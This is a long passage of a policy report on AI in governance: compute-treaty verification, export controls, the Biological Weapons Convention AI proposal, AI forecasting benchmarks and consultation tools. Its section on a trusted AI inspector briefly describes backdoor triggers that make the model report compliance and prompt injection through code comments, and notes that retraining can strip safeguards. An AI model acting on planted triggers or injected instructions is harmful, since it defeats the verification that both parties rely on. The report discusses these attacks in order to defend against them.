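A state that keeps to a limit on training compute can still improve its models' performance by using more compute for inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. A model that makes many attempts at a problem or reasons at length can do better than one that answers immediately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 10²⁶, reaches the same capability by using more compute on each answer. A training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would not catch this system.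 The compute thresholds the paper reviews, including the EU's, cover only training.

An agreement to hold back agents would have to deal with the fact that the same model can serve as a tool or an agent depending on the software around it. It would help to limit how much a state runs its models and to check which models it runs.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use, meaning that a major provider has it in production. By this measure they look much more mature than hardware mechanisms, but the rating covers only the underlying technology. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, since it could lie about which model it is running or tamper with the system meant to prove it. These are the most likely ways for a state to cheat on a treaty. Slightly retraining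 a model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Controls on the platform that serves the model may survive, but they don't apply to a small model run on a home computer.

The ratings are fairly consistent. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. This is a small check, and neither disagreement improves the outlook for treaties.

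To check which model a data centre is running, inspectors could take a random sample of its past answers and re-run the same questions on the declared model. Identical answers would be good evidence, but the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips because the order of the arithmetic varies slightly. Inspectors would have to allow for some mismatch, and a state could try to hide a modified model within that allowance. Baker and colleagues' technical analysis includes ways to control this variation.

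### An example with two rival states

Suppose two rival states, each with a million chips of the kind described above, agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

If two countries agree to cap the compute used in a training run, both begin by declaring their data centres, chips and large training runs. A language model can help by translating the declarations, comparing them with company filings and finding missing entries. It won't catch a false declaration that is consistent with everything else it reads. It also can't settle what the agreement should count as one run. A developer might get a stronger model while keeping each stage below the cap by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a finished one. The negotiators have to close those loopholes in the text of the agreement.

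Next, inspectors count the chips at declared sites and compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records. Software can match the numbers, and cameras with image recognition might count server racks, but people can do both without difficulty. The obstacle is getting access to the sites. Even if auditors met the 98.5 percent standard of the Plan A deal described earlier, up to 15,000 of a million chips could be missing. If a state could connect them all, it could use them to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months.

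Inspectors then check what the declared chips are doing. A forbidden run on 32,000 chips for 90 days uses 2.88 million chip-days out of the 365 million that a million chips provide in a year, which is about 0.8 percent. Suppose the chips record their work in blocks of equal size and inspectors choose blocks at random. If f is the forbidden share and n the number of blocks in the sample, the chance of finding at least one forbidden block is:

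P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Checking about 380 blocks gives a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one from the forbidden run. If the test recognises a forbidden block only half the time, inspectors need about 760, which is still a small number, so sampling takes little effort. Making a test that cheats can't fool is harder, because a state that learns to disguise its blocks can pass however many the inspectors check. AI classifiers could suggest other suspicious-looking blocks to check, but inspectors should keep the random sample, since a state could train its workloads to look ordinary to the classifier.

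The power sensors offer a separate check, but its value depends on their accuracy. If estimates of total compute can be off by 5 percent in a way that doesn't average out over time, a state could hide 18 million chip-days a year, enough for six forbidden runs. AI could help researchers build better models of how much power each kind of job should use, which would narrow the margin of error.

The last step is to look for undeclared sites, where AI probably adds most because analysts can't study every new warehouse in a country by eye. An image classifier could rank buildings by signs such as cooling equipment and heat, and other software could compare the list with electricity connections and construction permits. States can do much of this from outside, without the other side's consent. But someone still has to find out what is inside a building, and the mistaken American strike on a Sudanese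 factory in 1998 is a reason to inspect before acting. Small sites would be harder to find, though splitting a training run among many of them would also make the run harder to carry out.

An agreement can treat a state's refusal of an inspection as a violation. Baker and colleagues point to a similar presumption in nuclear non-proliferation. This gives states more reason to allow inspections, but if one still refuses, the other side has to decide whether to leave the agreement. That decision takes political will, which critics of the plan think is scarcer than information.

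Even perfect verification shows only that both states followed the rule. Baker and colleagues caution that working out which technical rules would reduce the danger is a separate problem. If better training methods make it possible to build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ FLOP, both states can build one while complying with a cap that allows that much compute.

### Whether both sides could trust an AI inspector

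The most ambitious use of AI in verification is as an inspector that reads a state's secret code and data and reports only whether the state complied. Human inspectors who see enough to check a training run may also learn how to copy it, and a state that fears this will keep them out. Forethought's proposal for an AI arms inspector, described earlier, is meant to solve this problem.

Suppose the two states wanted such an inspector for their training cap. It might work like this:

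1. They build a small computing cluster at a site that both guard, using chips that each side picks at random from a larger batch. Neither can then count on a chip it has sabotaged ending up in the machine.
2. They agree on the inspector's software and record a digital fingerprint of it, so that either side can detect a change.
3. The inspected state loads its code, data and training records. The cluster has no connection to the outside.
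4. The inspector answers "compliant", "not compliant" or "cannot tell".
5. Both sides watch while technicians destroy the cluster's memory.

Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters as infrastructure that states still have to build. These clusters would also be useful for re-running samples of declared work, so states could build them before anyone trusts an AI model to make judgments.

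Limiting each answer to three choices protects secrets quite well, because each answer can carry at most about 1.6 bits of information. A thousand questions would reveal no more than about 200 bytes, which is far too little to copy a model. But it could be enough to confirm one valuable fact, such as whether a developer uses a certain training method, so the states should agree on the questions in advance.

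It is harder to be sure that the inspector's answers are right. Whoever trained the model might have hidden a trigger in it, so that an innocent-looking phrase in the data makes it report compliance. The states could use two inspectors, one from each side, and refer disagreements to human experts. But each state might worry that the other's inspector would always accuse it, and the human experts might need to see the secrets the inspector was supposed to protect.

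The inspected state also writes everything the inspector reads, so it could put instructions in code comments that cause a language model to misjudge the rest of the code. Ansari's inference taxonomy includes this attack, prompt injection, among the threats from hostile users. Each side could test the inspector by planting violations in sample files and counting how many it catches. The results would be useful but would overstate the inspector's accuracy, because a state planning to cheat would save its best tricks for the real inspection.

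States should give as much of the verification work as possible to ordinary programs that both sides can read line by line. Adding up chip-hours, comparing fingerprints and checking that a re-run gives the same result don't require a language model. The model could then handle only the parts that need judgment, such as whether a program does what its description claims. Its errors would matter less, and experts from both sides would have less to argue about.

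An inspector of this kind is still non-agentic, because it answers a question and people decide what to do. It would stop being non-agentic if a "not compliant" answer automatically shut down a country's chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification methods that can also enforce agreements, and suggest that several parties approve any enforcement. They also warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, which is a reason to limit it to very large uses of compute.

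### Export controls

The United States already runs a large effort to control where AI chips go, without a treaty. In October 2022 and October 2023, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of AI chips above set performance thresholds. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Ansari points out that these controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect chips that reach China through other countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute in the cloud or combining many weaker chips. The controls don't give officials any of these abilities.

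AI tools look well suited to part of this work. They could compare customs records with company registers and flag a month-old firm that shares an address with a blacklisted buyer and has ordered a thousand chips. Cloud providers could use classifiers to find customers running large training jobs. But a suspicious address helps only if an officer can go there and count the chips, which may require a foreign government's consent. It isn't clear how much of this work the bureau's staff and software could do in 2026, or whether AI did any of it. The most useful evidence would be a record of diverted shipments that a tool found after ordinary checks missed them, along with the number of false leads officers pursued.

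Unlike a treaty, export controls let the US government make monitoring a condition of sale, so it doesn't have to persuade a rival to accept inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some country-wide restrictions, which also block harmless uses. Chip companies would then have a reason to support monitoring, because they could sell more. This makes exports a promising place to try meters on chips, as long as buyers can't easily get similar chips elsewhere.

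### The proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention with a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust". The 1972 convention bans the development of biological weapons but has no routine inspections. The proposal surprised diplomats because the United States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001, after years of negotiation.

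The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House and the State Department published no plan explaining it, and officials gave the public no further details for more than two months. According to a rumour in Geneva that The Trench couldn't confirm, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. Russia, which has often obstructed work on the convention, called the idea "brilliant", as Fluegel noted.

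The convention's members met in Geneva that December, and the United States submitted no working paper on the system. Instead, it held a lunchtime event on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI might help. He said it could assist states with their annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, and flag potentially dangerous research. National authorities could use it to monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and work out who was responsible. It could also improve screening of synthetic DNA orders.

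DiNanno said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing remarks on verification didn't connect it to AI. When an NGO representative asked how to ensure the system's effectiveness and keep states' confidence in it, the speakers avoided the question, according to The Trench. The event was mostly about public health and preparedness, so after three months the proposed system still had no design, operator or budget that others could assess.

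The experts' main technical objection is that the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and an observer can't immediately tell which a laboratory intends. More data doesn't necessarily help, because legitimate and illegitimate programmes may buy the same supplies. Compute is easier to monitor than biological work in this respect, because a training run above a numerical cap is a violation whatever its purpose.

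The available data are also limited. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* reports that, according to the convention's support unit in 2025, 113 states submitted annual reports but 74 of them restricted access to theirs. A system that used only public reports would cover only 39 states. It would also tend to flag rich, open countries because they publish a lot, and overlook those that publish little.

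An AI inspector that reads restricted reports without revealing them might help, but the question of who would run it remains. Many governments would resist a system controlled by the United States or a single company. Hostile states could also feed it false information. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that member states would reject unexplained judgments on their compliance, and proposes that the system only produce leads and give reasons for them. The state concerned would then have time to reply in writing before anyone started a formal consultation.

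This is a sensible non-agentic design, and the same article suggests a one-year voluntary trial. The software would use only open sources and available reports, looking for omissions and sudden changes, such as a laboratory that stops publishing. The trial could be judged by whether reports became more complete, how many questions it led states to resolve, and whether participants found it fair. These measures could show whether AI makes existing procedures easier to use, which would particularly help countries with few staff for this work. They wouldn't show whether the system could catch a secret weapons programme, since nobody would know how many it had missed.

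AI may be more useful for screening DNA orders, which doesn't depend on inspecting anyone's laboratory. Companies that make synthetic DNA currently compare orders with lists of dangerous organisms, so they can miss a new sequence that isn't on any list. A model that predicts what a sequence does might catch it and send the order to a person for review. Companies could adopt such tools without waiting for the convention's members to agree.

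Fluegel agrees with the technical objections but thinks many experts drew the wrong lesson from them. He saw the speech as a rare sign of American interest and urged members to sustain that interest by using AI, for example to help poorer countries with their reports. In his account, the tool's value is partly diplomatic, so it could help even if it never verified anything. By December 2025, however, he was warning that the opportunity might not last.

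The negotiations that might have taken up the idea were slow. In 2022, the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with 60 days of meetings over four years. Its session of 8–12 December 2025 ended without a final report, with about half the draft text agreed, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). On 15 December, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. Russia's long-standing objections to the way observers take part had already reduced earlier annual meetings to formalities, and no AI system would have resolved that dispute.

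In February 2026, states still disagreed on whether all verification measures should be legally binding. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the draft was green or yellow by the end of the session, up from about 60 percent at the start, but that the chair warned the remaining parts might be the hardest. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

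The August session made more progress. By its end, 93.5 percent of the draft was green (agreed) or yellow, and almost all of the verification text was green, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the verification text lists subjects for later discussion. An earlier draft proposed a new group to develop actual measures, so even full agreement would mainly start another negotiation. Transfers of biological materials and technology remained contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse.

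In the fourteen months after Trump's speech, the Biological Weapons Convention's working group met three times and adopted only procedural reports, so the convention entered December 2026 with no agreed AI verification system. The group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and the members' annual meeting was to follow on 14–16 December. In August, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned that the whole process could collapse if the group failed to agree.

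American interest in shared rules for AI had also weakened. The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully* reports that in September 2026, a year after proposing the system, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not join global regulation of AI and called such proposals a "globalist scheme". A government can reject rules on AI and still want AI to enforce other rules. But the system would need an operator, access to data and a procedure for disputes that all the members accept, and the United States would have to agree to be checked too.

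## Whether AI forecasts can help officials prepare

An agency can start using AI forecasts without anyone's consent, whereas arms inspectors need the consent of the state they inspect. Forethought wants better forecasting tools partly because they could give early warning. AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026, and the best are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Officials who govern AI also need forecasts about rare accidents, the distant future and laws not yet passed, and there is much less evidence on how well AI predicts those.

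AI forecasting tools came too late to help governments prepare before autonomous agents arrived around 2025. In 2024, the median member of the public still forecast better than every language model on the main benchmark. Governments therefore didn't miss an earlier chance to use these tools, and the useful question is whether today's tools can help them prepare for more capable agents.

### From a question to a score

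An official starts with a question that has a date and a clear answer, such as "Will any developer report a serious incident involving an AI agent to the safety institute by 30 June 2027?" An AI forecasting tool then searches for evidence, estimates how often similar things have happened, adjusts for what is different this time and gives a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a tool from the company FutureSearch. The tool was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a 7 percent chance, with reasons.

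The research stage looks a lot like the work of an agent, but the tool still counts as non-agentic AI because it only reads and calculates, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Simpler designs are falling behind. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests for automated forecasters (bots), enters some basic bots that search once and answer a standard prompt. The best of these came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

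When the date arrives, the organisers score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. Benchmarks average over many questions because a single score is weak evidence of skill. Even when a good forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, one in five should fail to happen.

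### How AI forecasters compare with people

Testing a model's forecasts on past events can overstate its skill, because its training data may include the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using only questions about events that are still in the future when the forecast is made. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, which the researchers update regularly. They also put 200 of the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events.

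Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 GPT-4.5 was the best model on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The median member of the public had fallen from 2nd to 22nd place in a year. By July 2026, the institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI. If the two were equally accurate, superforecasters would appear at least that far ahead 41 percent of the time by luck. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, where people had kept their lead longest.

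Superforecasters last answered questions for this comparison in 2024, so the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare scores on different questions. It acknowledges that this method gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without working in teams.

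Another weakness of market questions is that the AI system may see the market's current price. GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions did worse than the price they had received. None reliably beat it. When a busy market exists, an official can therefore look up the price instead. AI forecasts would be most useful on the many regulatory questions that no market covers, but the market half of the benchmark can't measure how good they are on those questions.

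The Metaculus contests compare people and bots directly. In spring 2026, bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same ones. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots had the last 90 minutes of that time. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots, and it picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals hadn't answered. On a yes-or-no question, the comparison is:

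score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60 percent probability and the bots gave it 49 percent, the bots would score about −20.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
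| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which found the difference far too small to rule out luck. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

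An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest, for the first time in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that bots took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so the contests against professionals are better evidence of parity.

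Cost may matter more to a public body than a small gain in accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas an AI forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, a safety institute updating a hundred forecasts every month would pay over $1 million a month for superforecasters and a few hundred dollars for FutureSearch.

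Buying AI forecasts could make officials dependent on the companies they regulate, as critics of the plan fear. In a Metaculus survey after the spring contest, the ten highest-placed respondents from outside the platform all reported using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

### The questions AI governance needs

Some contest questions are close to a regulator's work. Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and the Cup asked whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data-centre development. Others are far from it, such as the benchmark questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out.

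It is hard to tell from accuracy scores which tool forecasts rare events better. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophic AI accident is 10 percent each year. One tool forecasts 10 percent every year and another forecasts 2 percent. In a year without an accident, the second tool gets the better Brier score, 0.0004 against 0.01. The chance of five such years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so an institute that chose the tool with the better five-year score would probably choose the one that forecasts 2 percent.

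*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gets around the shortage of events by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast later turns, and the researchers then run the game to check the forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 for turn 90 and 0.264 for turn 270. Lower scores are better, and the turn 270 score is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time. The models also underestimated the risk of big shocks. For the most distant turns, they gave civilisations' treasuries a 10 percent chance of falling below a certain level, and the treasuries fell below it about half the time. The models had no web search, and the game's opponents follow fixed rules, so these figures don't transfer directly to politics. They do suggest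 that a good record on short-range forecasts is little evidence that long-range forecasts will be accurate.

Evidence on long-range forecasts is scarcer. The Cup covers four months. ForecastBench has questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those resolved so far are short-range. Four months' notice may be enough to line up evaluators for a model that a company is about to release. But a safety institute that needs 18 months to buy and introduce a new tool, like the one in the earlier example, would need forecasts that reach at least that far ahead.

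Officials preparing for agents most need forecasts of AI progress, and those forecasts have been poor. Leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. The institute also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and concluded in 2026 that the panel's median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

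Subject knowledge didn't give forecasters a general advantage in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast risks including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

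Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when each year is unlike the one before. Their underestimates of AI progress may also be one mistake counted many times, since AI abilities tend to rise together. If so, their record is better than it looks. Simple extrapolation has done better on at least one question. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in models' scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters on data questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November. According to the institute's own results, AI did so on data questions in May and on the other two measures in July, so the projections were one to four months too slow. An institute planning for agents should probably compare any forecast, human or AI, with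 a trend line and ask for a reason when the two differ.

### What happens if we pass this law

Policy questions are usually conditional. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts expect gradual improvement, but they still rated AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

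A correct conditional forecast can also mislead, because legislators tend to act when things are going badly. Suppose alarming and calm years are equally common, and a law on AI agents really does reduce accidents in both:

| | Alarming year | Calm year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of an accident without it | 40% | 10% |

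Suppose half of all years are alarming, and a law is more likely to pass in those years. If the law passes, the chance that the year is alarming is 80 percent, and the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 percent. If it doesn't pass, the chance that the year is alarming is 20 percent, and the chance of an accident is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but an official who reads the difference as the law's effect will wrongly conclude that the law causes accidents. The law lowers the risk from 40 to 30 percent in alarming years and from 10 to 5 percent in other years, so passing it whatever the year would lower the overall risk from 25 to 17.5 percent.

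Some companies offer a separate kind of forecast for this. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch tells customers to use a different function when they control the condition. Another approach is to forecast the outcome under many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the law. This is impractical for people but easy for an AI, though Astral Codex Ten reported no known studies of how well it works.

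Researchers can test forecasts of an intervention directly in Freeciv, because they can load a saved game and change one thing. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation to a republic and asked models to forecast what followed. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.360 on these questions and 0.169 on the ordinary ones. Adding a condition that changed nothing barely affected the score, so the wording alone doesn't explain the worse result. All nine models did show a small positive average on the paper's measure of gain from an intervention. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and neither result supports a firm conclusion.

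Someone also has to choose the questions. When AI systems wrote questions in Good Judgment's trials, they assumed data that didn't exist and set ambiguous criteria for deciding the answer. People can do this well with a careful method. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find near-term questions whose answers would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It then asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would shift their estimates. Questions from the interviews that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. It seems sensible for a safety institute to spend staff time on the list of questions and leave the first round of answers to AI.

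### Whether any government acts on them

Some governments have bought AI forecasts. Mantic, a London company whose bot came second in the Cup, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reported that an investor on Mantic's board said some government agencies had already integrated its AI, but Mantic declined to name its customers. The investor has a reason to present the company well, and neither report identifies a decision that a forecast influenced.

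Officials could get good forecasts before AI. By 2015, researchers had found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, and Good Judgment sells its forecasts to governments. AI should help a great deal if price and delay were what kept officials from using forecasts more, but officials who ignore forecasts because they are unwelcome or don't lead to any particular action will ignore cheap ones too. According to Astral Codex Ten, politicians are hard to persuade. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate.

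Officials can make a forecast harder to ignore by deciding in advance what probability would lead them to act. Suppose an emergency response team costs $2 million a year and would prevent $20 million of damage if a serious incident happened. The team is worth paying for when the chance of an incident in a given year is above 2/20, or 10 percent. A new forecast that raises the estimate from 5 to 15 percent should therefore lead to hiring, while one that raises it from 30 to 40 percent doesn't change the decision. If an institute writes down the 10 percent threshold beforehand, it has to explain itself if the forecast passes it and nobody acts. Accuracy matters around that threshold, so a tool that can't tell 5 percent from 15 percent is useless for this decision even if its average score is excellent.

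### Tests that would settle it

*No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes an experiment whose design comes close to what policymakers need. It covers five policy changes to the crowdsourced fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Language models and twelve people familiar with the system received the policy text and up to 90 days of earlier data, and forecast whether activity would rise, fall or stay about the same. The researchers estimated what would have happened without each change and used that estimate to score the forecasts. The 40 questions all concerned the same five changes, so the test is closer to five independent cases than to 40.

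The same method could work for AI laws if researchers collected far more cases. American states pass different rules at different times. Before each rule took effect, AI tools and human forecasters could predict outcomes with and without it, such as the number of incidents developers report. Researchers would need to register these forecasts in advance. They could later estimate what would have happened without the rule by looking at similar states that didn't have it.

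Testing whether forecasts affect decisions takes a separate experiment, which an agency could run on its own. Officials would write down their plans for, say, staffing or an inspection, and a random half would then see an AI forecast before making their final choice. The agency would compare how often each half changed its plans, and check a year or two later whether the changes had turned out well. If both halves changed their plans equally often, the forecasts would have had no effect on what officials did, however accurate they were.

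## Whether AI can improve public consultation and deliberation

Officials who write rules for AI need to know what the public will accept and which problems they have missed. AI can help by sorting written replies to a consultation, mapping opinion in a large online group, or drafting a statement that a divided group can accept. The UK government has tested sorting on live consultations, and the software tags replies about as consistently as a second person would. The evidence for drafting comes mostly from experiments with groups of about five people.

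Governments had several years to use these tools before AI agents were in wide use. The opinion-mapping software Polis dates from 2012, and the best-known drafting system runs on a language model from 2022. Governments can still start now, because using these tools does not require holding agents back.

### Sorting responses with Consult

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Civil servants or contractors usually read a sample, make a list of themes and then tag every reply by hand. The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the government, built a tool called Consult that does most of this work:

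1. Consult goes through all the replies to a question and proposes a list of themes.
2. Officials who know the policy merge, split, rename or add themes, and sign off the list.
3. A language model tags each reply with the themes it mentions.
4. Officials see how often each theme appears and read the replies behind it.

Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on procedures such as lip fillers. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* counts replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six officials checked every tag, and Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, measured how far they agreed with the tool. The measure is the F1 score:

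F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, and precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If the reviewer tags a reply with themes A and C and Consult tags it only with A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. The average F1 in Scotland was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's tags unchanged for 60 percent of replies. In an earlier test, two people chose identical tags 62 percent of the time.

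Makinson and colleagues call the effect on the ranking of themes negligible, because most themes moved by about one place or less. But on the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the reviewers counted A 250 times and B 329 times. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. Consult also rarely used the label "Other" for replies that fit no theme on the list, applying it 47 times, while the reviewers applied it 793 times. The reviewers later decided that Consult's original long list of themes had covered most of the replies they labelled "Other", and that they should have changed that list less.

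Later tests reported better scores:

| Test | F1, tool against a reviewer | F1, two reviewers | Did reviewers see the tool's tags first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier consultation) | Yes |
| Water industry review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Unclear |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Transport, blind test | 0.75 | – | No |
| Transport, live use | 0.93 | – | Yes |

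The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers the largest test, on disability benefits, with 87,738 replies and 125 reviewers. It concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. That comparison favours the tool, because each reviewer started from Consult's tags and edited them. Suppose two reviewers each independently correct a quarter of the replies. Each will match Consult on 75 percent of replies, but both will leave the tags unchanged on only about 56 percent. Consult would then seem to agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other, even if every correction was justified.

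The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) avoids this problem in its blind test, where analysts had tagged the replies without seeing the AI's answers. The department's tool, which is similar to Consult, scored 0.75 in that test and 0.93 in another where reviewers saw its answers first. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the blind score is safer to rely on. Where two people had tagged the same replies, the tool generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. This gives some support, free of anchoring, to the claim that the software matches a second human analyst.

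The savings are large for sorting replies but smaller for the whole job. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to the water review in about two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per reply, so they can only have checked a sample. The announcement says that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other, so the F1 scores in the table are a fairer comparison.

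The UK government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives an early estimate that Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods of analysis. The Department for Transport estimates savings of 50 to 70 percent of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, since people still have to review themes, manage the project and write the report. Checking every tag would use up much of the saving. At 19 seconds per reply, the median in the disability benefits test, 100,000 replies would take more than 500 hours. The May 2025 press release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* said officials would soon stop checking every reply by hand in major consultations. The transport evaluation suggests that staff spend their time on the list of themes and on reading replies to interpret the results.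 This seems right because so much depends on the list.

### Mapping opinion with Polis

Consult sorts whatever people happen to send in. Polis lets participants react to each other. People submit short statements, such as "drivers who carry passengers for money should have insurance", and vote on statements from others. The software then works as follows:

1. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records the votes in it.
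2. It estimates the missing votes from people who voted similarly, since hardly anyone votes on everything.
3. It puts people with similar votes into groups.
4. It shows how much support each statement has in each group, and picks out statements that all the groups tend to support.

Looking for support across groups can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. Statement A is supported by 95 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one, which is 78 percent overall. Statement B is supported by 75 percent of the large group and 70 percent of the small one, which is 74 percent overall. A gets more votes, but multiplying the two groups' support rates gives 0.095 for A and 0.525 for B, so the compromise wins easily.

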